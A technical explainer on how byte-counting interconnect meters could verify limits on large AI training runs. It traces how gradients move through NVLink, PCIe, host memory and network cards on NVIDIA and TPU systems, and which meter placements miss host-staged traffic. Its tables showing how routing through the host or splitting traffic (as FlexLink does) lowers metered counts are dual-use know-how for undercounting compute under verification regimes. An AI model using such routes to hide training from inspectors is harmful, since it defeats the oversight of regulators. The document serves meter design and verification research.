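# Routing AI training traffic through host memory and PCIe, and what interconnect meters must count

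## What does an interconnect meter count?

An interconnect meter counts the bytes that cross chosen links between AI chips. The idea is part of research on how governments could verify an agreement to limit large AI training runs. A large run uses thousands of chips, which exchange enormous amounts of data throughout. Running a finished model for users requires far less data exchange. If that difference is large and reliable, an inspector could use byte counts to learn something about the scale of a training run without access to the model, the code or the training data.

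### Why training needs a network

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. It runs on accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. For each batch of text, the accelerator runs the model forward, measures the error in its predictions, and works backward through the model to compute a gradient, which holds one number per parameter. Each number gives the direction and rate at which the error changes as that parameter changes. The training program uses the gradient to adjust every parameter, then starts the next batch.

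A single accelerator has too little memory to train a large model, and would take too long. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic for both limits. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 GB at two bytes each, and training often needs 4 to 10 times that to hold the gradients, the optimizer's running records and the intermediate results as well. A model of 1.3 billion parameters, small by present standards, would need more than three years on one GPU to process a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

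So developers split the work, and how they split it determines what the accelerators exchange. Under data parallelism, every accelerator holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. The copies stay identical only if they all apply the same update, so before each update the accelerators add their gradients together. They do this with an all-reduce, which sums a tensor (an array of numbers) across many accelerators and gives each of them the result. Pipeline parallelism cuts the model into consecutive groups of layers and puts each group on a different accelerator. Each accelerator passes activations (the intermediate results of the computation) to the next one and the matching gradients back to the previous one. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer. In the basic scheme, this requires four all-reduces per layer for every batch, two in the forward pass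 and two in the backward pass.

The number of bytes in an all-reduce depends on the algorithm. For large tensors the usual choice is a ring. Each of N accelerators cuts its gradient, M bytes in size, into N equal chunks. It sends one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum along. After N − 1 rounds every accelerator holds one chunk that is fully summed. The finished chunks then travel round the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until everyone has all of them. Each round costs an accelerator M/N bytes of sending, so in total it sends

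2(N − 1)/N × M bytes.

This approaches 2M as the number of accelerators grows. For example, Avesani and colleagues use a small model with 128 million parameters, whose gradient is 256 MB at two bytes per value. With eight GPUs, each sends 2 × 7/8 × 256 = 448 MB per update, and together they send about 3.6 GB.

However, a byte count does not convert directly into an amount of training. If each GPU sent its whole gradient to the seven others, it would send 1,792 MB for the same update. The choice of parallelism changes the count far more. On the tutorial's figures, splitting the same model and batch by tensor parallelism takes 768 all-reduces of about 50 MB each, so each GPU sends roughly 68 GB, some 150 times the data-parallel figure for identical training. The ratio would be smaller for a larger model, because gradients grow with the parameter count and activations grow much more slowly.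 But a meter's designer still has to know which kind of traffic crosses the metered link. Developers commonly keep tensor parallelism on the fastest links, inside one server, and run data and pipeline parallelism between servers.

### Inside an eight-GPU server

NVIDIA's DGX B300, one generation behind the company's newest, is a typical machine of this kind. Its eight GPUs sit on one board and connect to each other through dedicated switch chips over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct link between GPUs. The server also has two CPUs with 2 TB of their own memory. The CPUs, this host memory and the devices attached to them make up the host.

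PCIe, the standard bus for connecting components inside a computer, links the GPUs to the CPUs and to the network interface cards (NICs). PCIe switches let several devices share one connection, so a GPU and a NIC on the same switch can exchange data without going through a CPU. Eight NICs, one per GPU, connect to the cluster network, where GPUs in different servers exchange training data. Two data processing units (DPUs), which are NICs with their own processors, connect to the storage and management networks. Cisco's reference design for B300 servers makes the same division, with the eight NICs carrying "east-west" traffic within the cluster and the DPUs carrying "north-south" traffic in and out of it.

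Manufacturers' bandwidth figures for NVLink and PCIe usually add the two directions together, while their NIC figures are in bits and cover one direction. The table uses the same unit for all of them and counts directions the same way.

| Link in a B300 server | What it joins | Speed in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | each GPU to the other seven | 900 GB/s per GPU |
| GPU-paired NIC | the server to the cluster network | 100 GB/s per card, eight cards |
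| PCIe Gen5 x16 | the GPU board to the CPUs | 64 GB/s per link, eight links |
| DPU | the server to storage and management networks | 50 GB/s per card, two cards |
| Management port | the server to administrators' tools | about 0.1 GB/s |

The NVLink figure of 900 GB/s is half of the 1.8 TB/s that Supermicro (2025) lists for its B300 servers. NVIDIA specifies the number and type of PCIe links. Their speed, 64 GB/s, is half of the 128 GB/s that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives for the H100, an older GPU with the same type of connection. NVIDIA also asks for at least 500 GB/s of host memory bandwidth, which all traffic through the host must share.

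NVIDIA lists 28.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth for the newest-generation eight-GPU DGX Rubin NVL8, twice the B300 total. The GPU-paired NICs stay at 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s), and the DPUs now reach 800 Gb/s too, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*. A card meant for storage and management can therefore be as fast as one meant for training traffic, so a meter's designer can no longer dismiss it as a slow alternative route for that traffic.

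Each server connects to several networks. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists an 800 Gb/s fabric for computation and a separate 400 Gb/s fabric for storage in the company's standard B300 cluster. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* adds two management networks. One reaches a slower tier of storage and connects the cluster to outside services such as code repositories. The other connects only the equipment's management ports.

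### Why bytes might be evidence of training

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for verifying training rules, observed that large training runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators with high bandwidth between them, while inference (running a trained model) needs far less bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) estimates the bandwidth needed to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on groups of 128 H100s, with each group holding one copy of the model. The gradient is about 810 GB and a batch took about 6.2 seconds, so each group has to send and receive roughly 131 GB every second if a central server collects the gradients and returns the average. In a ring, each group would send nearly twice as much.

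When the same 128 accelerators are answering users' questions, the traffic crossing the group's boundary is text. Scher and Thiergart estimate it at 85 KB per second by scaling up Meta's published inference speeds and allowing a generous 17 bits per token. The training figure is about 1.5 million times larger.

This very wide gap exists only at the boundary of the group. Inference on large models is also more efficient when tensor parallelism spreads them over many accelerators, so the links inside the group are busy during both training and inference. A high count on NVLink is therefore weak evidence of training, much weaker than a high count between groups.

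The gap between training and inference traffic may also shrink. Some training methods let each group work alone for many steps before sharing its results, and others compress the gradients. Scher and Thiergart guess that combining the two could cut traffic 10,000-fold, to about 13 MB per second, which is still about 150 times the inference figure. The guess is rough, as they acknowledge, because it multiplies the reduction from less frequent sharing, found in models of around a billion parameters or fewer, by the reduction from compression, found in fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model). Pipeline parallelism between groups also narrows the gap, to a factor they estimate at 1,000 or more before any compression. And if developers came to spend most of their computation on generating synthetic training data, most of a training project would look like inference from outside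 the group. Byte counts therefore reflect how training works at present, and any threshold would need regular revision.

### Recording traffic and blocking it

Scher and Thiergart did this arithmetic for a bandwidth limit, which blocks traffic, whereas a meter only records it. Their example limit is 1 Mb/s in each direction between groups, while an ordinary data-centre link might carry 400 Gb/s. The limit is meant to make large-scale training around 100 times slower while leaving text inference almost unaffected. At 1 Mb/s, loading the Llama model into a group would take 75 days, so the scheme needs a physical switch that restores full bandwidth periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours.

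The limit adapts an earlier idea, the "fixed set", which is a small group of accelerators authorised to connect only to one another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2024 report by Kulp and others. Accelerators in a fixed set have high bandwidth among themselves and very little to anything outside, which makes it hard to combine many sets into one large training cluster. The 2025 paper also describes a looser version, a cap on the number of connected chips or on their total bandwidth, which a regulator could raise or lower. Scher and Thiergart's version uses networking equipment, so it could work with chips already in service, though inspectors would need physical access to the building.

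rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal, keeps the two functions apart. It lists metering as a means of oversight, and fixed sets and bandwidth bottlenecks as means of enforcement. The distinction affects the design. A limit has to be low enough to spoil training and high enough for permitted work, and somebody must choose that number in advance. A meter can leave the traffic at full speed, but somebody must interpret the count afterwards, and the count supports a conclusion about training only if it includes the routes that training data could take.

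Counting traffic also takes much less storage than copying it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that a single network tap storing all the data it sees would fill a 1 TB drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. A byte counter keeps only a running total, so an inspector who doubts the total has no data with which to re-run the computation and check it.

### Where a meter could sit

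There are five main candidates, and they produce different numbers for the same training run.

- A meter on the NVLink ports counts what GPUs exchange directly within a server or rack. This includes most tensor-parallel traffic, in training and inference alike.
- On the NICs paired with GPUs, it counts what servers exchange over the cluster network, which is where gradients normally travel in a large run.
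- On all NICs, it adds the storage and management cards, and so covers everything that enters or leaves the server over a network.
- At the accelerator edge, the boundary of the chip's package, it counts every byte that enters or leaves the accelerator, over NVLink or PCIe and whatever the destination.
- At the boundary of a sealed, tamper-evident enclosure, it counts what crosses the enclosure wall and nothing that moves within.

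Meters closer to the chip cover more of the traffic but are harder to build. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judges it very difficult to tap NVLink or the chip's memory, because the links run at terabytes per second, NVLink is proprietary, and the memory shares a package with the processor. Taps on NICs and switches handle around 100 GB/s and work with more open standards, but they capture less of the activity. O'Gara and colleagues note that switches and NICs have information only about the devices connected directly to them. A host CPU has access to its own server's PCIe and network interfaces but may have no information about the wider cluster.

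For the accelerator edge, Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a trusted component on the only data path into and out of the accelerator. They also discuss enclosures ranging from a single chip to a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But the more accelerators an enclosure holds, the sooner one of them will need repair, and a single breach exposes them all. An enclosure around a group of 128 accelerators would put the meter where Scher and Thiergart found the gap.

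The outermost position for a meter is the edge of the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) place taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world and compute a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that passes, to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving unnoticed. Gradients moving between servers in the same building never cross those taps, and the paper leaves taps on the internal network to later work.

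A meter counts only the traffic on the links it covers. If an inspector meters only the NVLink ports and the GPU-paired NICs, a gradient that leaves the GPU over PCIe, passes through host memory and goes out through a storage card adds nothing to either count. O'Gara and colleagues list a route of this kind among possible attacks, in which data crosses PCIe to the CPU and reaches other accelerators from there instead of using NVLink. They expect a performance penalty but do not estimate its size. An inspector could leave PCIe and the host's links unmetered if the penalty is severe enough to ruin a large training run, but would need to meter them if it is mild.

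## What route does a gradient take when it passes through the host?

On NVIDIA hardware, gradients usually move between GPUs through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective operations such as all-reduce. NCCL chooses a route for each pair of GPUs based on the hardware it finds. Most of the steps below come from *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which traced the routes through the source code of version 2.19.1. That version is now old, but *Zero-SM NCCL* (2026) describes the same division of work between GPU and CPU in the current library.

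NCCL splits a large gradient into blocks of up to 512 KiB and moves them through a buffer with eight slots, so one block can be on the network while the GPU fills the next slot. The routes differ mainly in where this buffer sits. If it is in GPU memory, the gradient never enters host memory. In a "host-staged" transfer, the buffer is in host memory, so the GPU's data goes to the CPU's memory first and continues from there.

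The first three routes below carry one block from GPU A in one server to GPU B in another.

### Directly from GPU memory to the network

RDMA (remote direct memory access) lets the NICs in two servers move data from one server's memory to the other's without either CPU copying it. GPUDirect RDMA extends this to GPU memory.

1. GPU A reads the block from its own memory and writes it into the buffer, which is also in GPU A's memory.
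2. A CPU thread, called the proxy thread, tells the NIC to send the block. The thread handles a short instruction and none of the data.
3. The NIC reads the block from GPU A's memory over PCIe.
4. The NIC sends the block across the cluster network.
5. The NIC in the other server writes the block into GPU B's memory over PCIe.
6. GPU B reads the block, adds its own gradient values and stores the sum, which it then passes to the next GPU in the ring.

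Newer software can shorten this route. *Zero-SM NCCL* uses a feature that gives the NIC access to the training program's own buffers, so the copy in step 1 is unnecessary. The GPU can also instruct the NIC directly, without a proxy thread (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying NVSHMEM*). A log of CPU-initiated network operations would not include these transfers, although the bytes would still cross the same links.

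The route also depends on where the NIC sits. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) describes the best case as a path with only PCIe switches between the GPU and the NIC. A path through one CPU is slower, and a path across two CPUs may be extremely slow or unreliable. According to Hu and colleagues, NCCL uses GPUDirect RDMA only when the GPU and the NIC share a PCIe switch. A GPU normally shares a switch with its paired NIC, but a storage card elsewhere in the server may not be on that switch, in which case NCCL would send the block through host memory.

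### Through host memory, then RDMA

1. GPU A reads the block from its memory and writes it over PCIe into a buffer in host memory. The buffer is "pinned", meaning that the operating system keeps it at a fixed physical address so that devices can use it directly.
2. The proxy thread tells the NIC to send the block.
3. The NIC reads the block from host memory over PCIe.
4. The NIC sends the block across the network.
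5. The NIC in the other server writes the block into a pinned buffer in that server's host memory.
6. A proxy thread there starts a copy, and the block crosses PCIe from host memory into GPU B's memory.
7. GPU B adds its own values.

The CPUs still only coordinate, but each server's host memory handles one write and one read for every block the server sends or receives. In a ring, each GPU receives as much as it sends, so for every gigabyte a GPU sends, its server's host memory handles four gigabytes of reads and writes.

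NCCL sends gradients through host memory when the NIC can't access GPU memory directly. Even when the NIC can, NCCL uses host memory for some small messages sent in its low-latency mode, because the CPU can check for new data much faster in its own memory than in the GPU's. This mode adds a 4-byte flag to every 4 bytes of data, so a meter on the link would count about twice the real payload. Large gradients normally travel in the high-bandwidth mode, which has no such flags. Converting a byte count into gradient size would therefore require knowing which mode NCCL was using.

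### Through host memory, then ordinary TCP

If the NIC does not support RDMA, NCCL falls back on TCP sockets, the interface that most programs use to communicate over a network.

1. GPU A's block crosses PCIe into a pinned buffer in host memory.
2. The CPU passes the block to the operating system, which normally copies it into network buffers of its own, also in host memory.
3. The NIC reads the data from those buffers over PCIe.
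4. The NIC sends the data across the network as TCP packets.
5. The NIC in the other server writes the packets into the operating system's buffers in host memory.
6. The CPU there puts the data back in order and copies it into a pinned buffer.
7. The block crosses PCIe into GPU B's memory, and GPU B adds its own values.

The CPUs now copy every byte. Each server's host memory takes two writes and two reads per block, twice as many as with RDMA, although the CPU's caches can absorb some of them.

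Once a gradient is in host memory, it can leave through any network card that the CPU can use. TCP works on all of them, and many storage cards also support RDMA. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) describes one such storage card in each server that trained DeepSeek-V3. It ran at 400 Gb/s, as fast as each of the server's eight GPU-paired NICs.

### Between two GPUs in the same server

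Two GPUs in one server can exchange a block through host memory without using a network card at all:

1. GPU A reads the block from its memory and writes it over PCIe into a host buffer that both GPUs can use.
2. The block crosses PCIe from that buffer into GPU B's memory.

A gradient passing through the host is written to host memory once and read from it once. The CPU sets up the buffer and may coordinate the copies, but it may do very little during the transfer if the GPUs check a shared counter themselves, as they do in Shen, Zhang and Zhao's *FlexLink* (2025).

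Inside a server, NCCL uses NVLink when it is available. Without NVLink, it can have one GPU access the other's memory directly over PCIe, bypassing host memory. If direct access is unavailable or slow, as it often is when the two GPUs are attached to different CPUs, NCCL uses a shared buffer in host memory. On some machines with two CPUs, it may instead send the data out through one GPU's NIC and back in through the other's, so a NIC meter can count traffic between two GPUs in the same server.

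### Which meters count each route

The table shows what a meter at each of the five positions counts for each of these routes. The entries apply when a NIC meter counts bytes at the network port and each sealed enclosure holds one or more whole servers. A dash means the meter counts nothing.

| Route | NVLink ports | GPU-paired NICs | All NICs | Accelerator edge | Enclosure wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
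| NVLink within a server | GPU to GPU | – | – | GPU to GPU | – |
| Direct PCIe within a server | – | – | – | GPU to GPU | – |
| Shared host buffer | – | – | – | GPU to host, host to GPU | – |
| GPUDirect RDMA | – | server to server | server to server | GPU to NIC, NIC to GPU | server to server, if in different enclosures |
| Host memory, then RDMA | – | server to server, if through a paired NIC | server to server | GPU to host, host to GPU | server to server, if in different enclosures |
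| Host memory, then TCP | – | server to server, if through a paired NIC | server to server | GPU to host, host to GPU | server to server, if in different enclosures |

Only the accelerator-edge column has an entry in every row. GPU A computes the gradient and holds it in memory inside its own package, so the data has to leave that package to reach host memory. A host-staged transfer can bypass the NVLink ports and the paired NICs, but it must still cross the accelerator edge. Adding up edge counts for a whole cluster counts each block twice, once when it leaves GPU A and once when it enters GPU B.

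Sending a gradient through host memory does not by itself reduce the bytes counted at each GPU's edge. In NCCL's ring, the GPUs add the gradients together, so each block has to enter every GPU in the ring, and each GPU sends nearly twice the size of the gradient whichever route the blocks take. The count would fall if the CPU added the gradients in host memory, as it does in DeepSeek's HFReduce library. Each GPU would then send its gradient once and receive the total once, which would roughly halve the bytes it sends.

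The NVLink column is also empty for GPUDirect RDMA, the normal route for gradients between servers. Shen and colleagues point out that in most servers, a GPU's traffic to its NIC and its traffic to the CPU start on the same PCIe link. An NVLink-only meter therefore misses the network traffic of an ordinary training run, even if the operator isn't trying to evade the meter.

A PCIe meter's count also depends on where the meter is placed. On the GPU's link, it counts each outgoing block once, whether the block is going to the NIC or to host memory. At the CPU's end of the bus, it can miss GPUDirect RDMA traffic entirely, because the PCIe switch sends the block to the NIC without passing it through the CPU. The same meter would count a host-staged block twice in the sending server, once on its way into host memory and again on its way out to the NIC.

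### Superchips with a faster link to the CPU

NVIDIA combines its Grace and Vera CPUs with its GPUs in "superchips", where a link called NVLink-C2C (chip-to-chip) joins CPU and GPU. NVLink-C2C is separate from the NVLink ports that connect GPUs to one another, so a meter on those ports would not count the traffic that crosses it.

The link has much more bandwidth than PCIe. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists 900 GB/s for the Grace Blackwell generation and 1.8 TB/s for Vera Rubin. NVIDIA specifies the 1.8 TB/s for a superchip with one CPU and two GPUs, so each GPU gets about 450 GB/s in each direction. That is seven times the speed of the PCIe Gen5 links to the CPUs in a B300 server. It is also twice the per-GPU network bandwidth NVIDIA lists, so on these machines the leg from the GPU to the host need not be slower than the network.

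An experiment on an earlier superchip, Grace Hopper, gives some idea of the effect. *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (2024) reports tests of all-reduces on data held in different memories. Performance was about the same whether the data was in the GPU's memory or in the same superchip's CPU memory, but it fell severely when the data was in another superchip's CPU memory.

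Superchips also make the accelerator edge harder to define. If a designer draws the boundary around the GPU package, NVLink-C2C crosses it and a meter there can count the traffic. If the boundary encloses the whole superchip, the CPU and its memory are inside, and two GPUs could exchange gradients through that memory without any data crossing the boundary.

### Separate network and CPU paths in the GB300

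The GB300, the later version of Grace Blackwell, moves the GPU's network traffic onto a separate link to avoid a bottleneck at the CPU. The GPU and its ConnectX-8 NIC both support PCIe Gen6, which is fast enough for the NIC's full 800 Gb/s, but the Grace CPU supports only Gen5. According to NVIDIA's *Enabling Fast Inference and Resilient Training with NCCL 2.27*, sending network traffic through the CPU would limit it to 400 Gb/s.

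The ConnectX-8 has two PCIe connections. A Gen6 link goes directly to the GPU and carries GPUDirect RDMA traffic, and a Gen5 link goes to the CPU. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* shows the same separation on a GB300 machine, where the GPU and the NIC's direct interface share one PCIe domain and the ordinary NIC interface is in another.

The two kinds of traffic appear to have shared the chip link on the GB200, the GB300's predecessor. Burstein's *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (2025), an NVIDIA presentation, lists saving NVLink-C2C bandwidth as a benefit of the new arrangement, which implies that network traffic used to cross that link. Shen and colleagues also describe the path as shared on the GB200 and separate on the GB300. But the model name may not be enough to tell which arrangement a particular machine uses, because NVIDIA's *Platform Software and Configuration* lists driver support for the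 direct interface on both models.

| Machine | GPU to other GPUs | GPU to NIC | GPU to host memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 server with eight GPUs | NVLink | PCIe | PCIe |
| GB200 with a shared path | NVLink | NVLink-C2C | NVLink-C2C |
| GB300 | NVLink | PCIe | NVLink-C2C |

A host-staged block on a GB300 leaves the GPU over NVLink-C2C, enters the Grace CPU's memory, and then crosses PCIe to a network card. That card can be the same ConnectX-8 that carries the direct traffic, in which case a meter on its network port counts both the staged and direct traffic. It can also be the separate BlueField-3 that NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists for storage and in-band management, in which case a meter on the paired NICs would not count the block.

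The effect of adding PCIe to an NVLink meter therefore depends on the machine. On a B300 server, counts on each GPU's NVLink ports and PCIe link cover all the routes described here. On a GB300, the same counts would include GPUDirect RDMA but miss every host-staged block. On a GB200 with a shared path, they would miss both kinds of traffic.

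## Do real systems already send training traffic through the host?

Yes, and some do it at large scale. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek built a cluster of 10,000 GPUs in which the CPUs add up the gradients. Until 2026, Google's TPUs used host memory whenever a training job was too large for one group of directly connected chips. Neither company built its system to evade a meter, but the systems' measurements give some idea of how well a host route can work when engineers put effort into it.

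### DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer 2

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024) describes a DeepSeek cluster that dates from 2021, when most popular models had fewer than a billion parameters. It has about 1,250 servers, each with eight A100 GPUs, which are several generations behind today's. The GPUs are PCIe cards, the cheaper version of the A100. The servers originally had no NVLink and only one 200 Gb/s (25 GB/s) NIC each, whereas NVIDIA's own eight-GPU A100 server, the DGX A100, connects its GPUs by NVLink and has nine NICs. In DeepSeek's servers, the GPUs and the NIC plug straight into the CPUs, without PCIe switches.

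DeepSeek built the cluster this way to save money. An and colleagues estimated that it cost about half as much as an equivalent cluster of DGX A100s. It needed 122 network switches instead of 1,320, and each server drew 2,500 watts instead of 4,200. But DeepSeek's engineers had to move gradients with far less networking hardware.

NCCL performed badly on these servers. Without a PCIe switch, direct traffic between a GPU and the NIC has to go through the CPU's own PCIe circuits, and the AMD processors in many of the servers lack a feature that speeds up such transfers. DeepSeek measured a maximum of about 9 GiB/s between a GPU and the NIC, less than 40% of what the NIC could carry. So the engineers wrote their own library, HFReduce, which performs an all-reduce through host memory:

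1. Each GPU copies a chunk of its gradient over PCIe into host memory. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that only moves data, does this while the rest of the GPU keeps computing.
2. When the chunk has arrived from all eight GPUs, the CPU adds the eight versions together.
3. The servers combine their sums over the network by RDMA. They form two overlapping trees, and in each tree the sums travel up to the root and the total travels back down. The CPUs do the adding here too.
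4. The CPU sends the total back to every GPU over PCIe.

Because the CPUs do the adding, each GPU sends about half as many bytes as in a ring.

An and colleagues compared HFReduce and NCCL on a 186 MiB all-reduce across 16 to 1,440 GPUs. HFReduce ran at 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s and NCCL at 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s. At those speeds, the operation takes 24 to 31 milliseconds with HFReduce and 41 to 122 milliseconds with NCCL.

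The host route clearly outperformed the direct route, but this hardware supported the direct route poorly. Current NVIDIA servers have the PCIe switches and NVLink that DeepSeek's originally lacked. Fire-Flyer 2 is good evidence that a large cluster can exchange gradients through host memory, but not that the host route would outperform the direct one on a modern server.

### How host memory limited HFReduce

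The gradients pass in and out of host memory many times during one all-reduce. This table shows the reads and writes in one server, measured in units of one GPU's gradient size.

| Stage | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs copy their gradients into host memory | 0 | 8 |
| The CPU adds the eight gradients | 8 | 1 |
| The server exchanges sums with other servers | 3 | 2 |
| The GPUs receive the total | 2 | 0 |

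That makes 24 memory operations for each unit of data. The servers' memory could sustain about 320 GB/s in practice, so HFReduce could process gradients at no more than 320 / 24 = 13.3 GB/s. This ceiling depends on an optimisation in the last stage, where the CPU reads the total once for every four GPUs and sends it to all four from its cache. Ordinary copies would take eight reads instead of two, raising the count to 30 and lowering the ceiling to 10.7 GB/s.

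After allowing for the network and the all-reduce algorithm, An and colleagues expected about 12 GB/s. They measured slightly more than 8 GB/s, and they attribute the gap to the PCIe layout. A single GPU can send over 27 GB/s to the CPU, but two of the eight GPUs share a port that carries about 37 GB/s in total, and less when data moves in both directions. Since the CPU can't finish adding a chunk until all eight versions arrive, those two GPUs slow down the other six.

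Both limits come from the host hardware of the time. A server with faster memory, or with a separate port for every GPU, would have a higher ceiling.

### What DeepSeek did for larger models

HFReduce also sped up whole training runs. VGG16, an image-recognition model, trained in half the time it took with NCCL and the standard data-parallel tool in the machine-learning framework PyTorch.

An and colleagues report that going from 64 to 512 GPUs cut the time per training step for LLaMa-13B, a language model, from 64.118 to 9.717 seconds. They give the parallel efficiency as 91%, where 100% would mean that eight times as many GPUs made each step eight times as fast. But those step times give a 6.6-fold speed-up, which is an efficiency of 82%. The 91% is probably a mistake, because the same calculation reproduces their figure of 76% for another model, DeepSeekMoE-16B, going from 40 to 640 GPUs.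 Even 82% is a good result for a cluster with one NIC for every eight GPUs.

The LLaMa result is weaker evidence about the host route than it looks, because the run also used pipeline parallelism. DeepSeek's servers carried NCCL traffic alongside HFReduce traffic, and An and colleagues don't report how much of the LLaMa run's traffic took each route. The efficiency figure also compares training on 512 GPUs with training on 64, so it wouldn't reflect a host-route slowdown that was equal at both sizes.

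When DeepSeek moved on to large language models, it added NVLink bridges that join the GPUs in pairs at 600 GB/s. It added them for tensor parallelism, which performs all-reduces inside every layer. The bridges also raised HFReduce's speed above 10 GB/s, because each pair of GPUs now added its gradients together over NVLink first and sent less data through host memory. For its next generation of servers, DeepSeek planned one NIC per GPU, as in NVIDIA's designs. These servers were meant for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and have to send tokens to the GPUs that hold those parameters.

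So DeepSeek found the host route good enough for data parallelism and bought faster links for more demanding traffic. This should concern meter designers, because a meter between groups of accelerators relies on data-parallel gradient traffic to identify a large training run.

The cluster's network would also have complicated metering, because each server's only NIC carried both gradients and storage traffic, in separate queues. A simple byte counter on the NIC would have counted incoming training data from storage together with outgoing gradients.

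### FlexLink's split between NVLink and the host

FlexLink, a library from Shen and colleagues, sends traffic over NVLink and through the host at the same time. They developed it on a server with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA designed to comply with restrictions in certain markets. The H800's NVLink runs at 400 GB/s, counting both directions, compared with 900 GB/s on the H100. During an all-reduce, NVLink is full while the PCIe links and the NICs are almost idle.

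FlexLink splits each operation's data into three parts. One part travels over NVLink, one goes over PCIe through a buffer in host memory, and one leaves through one GPU's NIC and comes back in through another's. The operation finishes only when all three parts have arrived, so giving too much data to a slow route would delay the whole operation. FlexLink spends about ten seconds at the start timing the routes and shifting data between them until they take about the same time. It then keeps checking during the run and makes small corrections.

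Shen and colleagues tested the all-reduce and the all-gather, in which every GPU collects the pieces of a tensor that the other GPUs hold, without adding anything. These are their results for 256 MB messages:

| Operation | GPUs | NCCL (GB/s) | FlexLink (GB/s) | Gain | Data moved off NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | 2 | 139 | 175 | 26% | 21% |
| All-reduce | 4 | 98 | 118 | 20% | 18% |
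| All-reduce | 8 | 107 | 109 | 2% | 2% |
| All-gather | 2 | 132 | 161 | 22% | 19% |
| All-gather | 4 | 49 | 62 | 27% | 22% |
| All-gather | 8 | 21 | 26 | 24% | 19% |

FlexLink improved on NCCL by up to 23% even without the NICs, using host memory as its only extra route.

The gains are about what simple arithmetic predicts. If NVLink is the bottleneck and a share *s* of the data goes elsewhere, NVLink carries only 1 − *s* of the data, so the operation speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Moving 22% of the data should therefore give a 28% gain, and Shen and colleagues measured 27%.

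A meter on the NVLink ports would therefore count 22% fewer bytes for the same work. But the operation also finishes about 21% sooner, so the number of bytes per second hardly changes. An inspector watching for a drop in the rate of NVLink traffic would notice nothing, and an estimate of training based on total bytes would be about a fifth too low. Moving traffic off the metered link makes the work faster here, so an operator might do it without considering the meter.

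An error of a fifth is small compared with the thousandfold or larger gaps that Scher and Thiergart estimated between training and inference, so FlexLink could not hide a large training run from a meter with that much margin. The error would matter if a rule set a precise limit on NVLink bytes.

The gain is much smaller for an all-reduce across all eight GPUs, the operation closest to ordinary data-parallel training in such a server. A ring all-reduce there takes 14 sequential steps, and the PCIe and NIC routes add more latency than NVLink at each one, so FlexLink left 98% of the data on NVLink. An all-gather takes only seven steps, and FlexLink still sped it up. Some training methods store a different part of the model on each GPU and use all-gathers to assemble layers as needed, so they might benefit more. However, Shen and colleagues timed only the communication and left tests of full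 training for later.

### How much bandwidth sits idle

Shen and colleagues also worked out how much unused bandwidth other servers have. The table below gives their figures per GPU, with both directions added together. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the share of the data that would move off NVLink if every link ran at its full rated speed and all finished at the same time.

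| GPU | NVLink (GB/s) | Link to CPU (GB/s) | NIC (GB/s) | Idle bandwidth relative to NVLink | Share that could leave NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 400 | 64 | 50 | 16% | 14% |
| H800 | 400 | 128 | 100 | 32% | 24% |
| H100, H200, H20 | 900 | 128 | 100 | 14% | 12% |
| GB200 | 1,800 | 400 | 200 | 22% | 18% |
| GB300 | 1,800 | 400 | 200 | 33% | 25% |

Only the GB300, with its separate network path, can add the NIC's bandwidth to that of the CPU link. The H800's figure is high because its NVLink is slow. FlexLink's best result, 22%, is already close to the 24% in the last column, so better software would gain little more on that machine. On an H100, an operator could move only about an eighth of the data to the slower routes before they delayed the work, though the operator could move more by accepting slower training.

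Shen and colleagues call the simpler approach of staging data through CPU-managed memory "fundamentally flawed", because the extra copies and the CPU's involvement add too much delay. FlexLink's own PCIe route also writes every block into host memory and reads it out again, but it uses two buffers, so that one block can enter while another leaves, and places them in the memory nearest to the GPU. The GPUs also coordinate the transfers largely by themselves. The objection therefore applies to poorly designed staging, and a regulator who tested a simple version and found it slow would learn little about what a skilled operator could achieve.

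### Google's TPUs

A TPU connects to its neighbours over Google's own chip-to-chip links, and Google calls a group of chips joined this way a slice. Customers can train on more chips than one slice holds by combining slices with a feature called Multislice. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU Multislice Overview*, data travels between slices through the host CPUs, which receive it from the chips and send it over the data-centre network.

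Multislice is a standard product, and with the fourth generation of TPUs it was the way to train on more than 4,096 chips at once. Google's compiler generates the code for these transfers and overlaps them with computation, so developers can use the host route without programming it themselves. Google recommends data parallelism between slices for typical language models and advises against tensor parallelism there, a division much like DeepSeek's.

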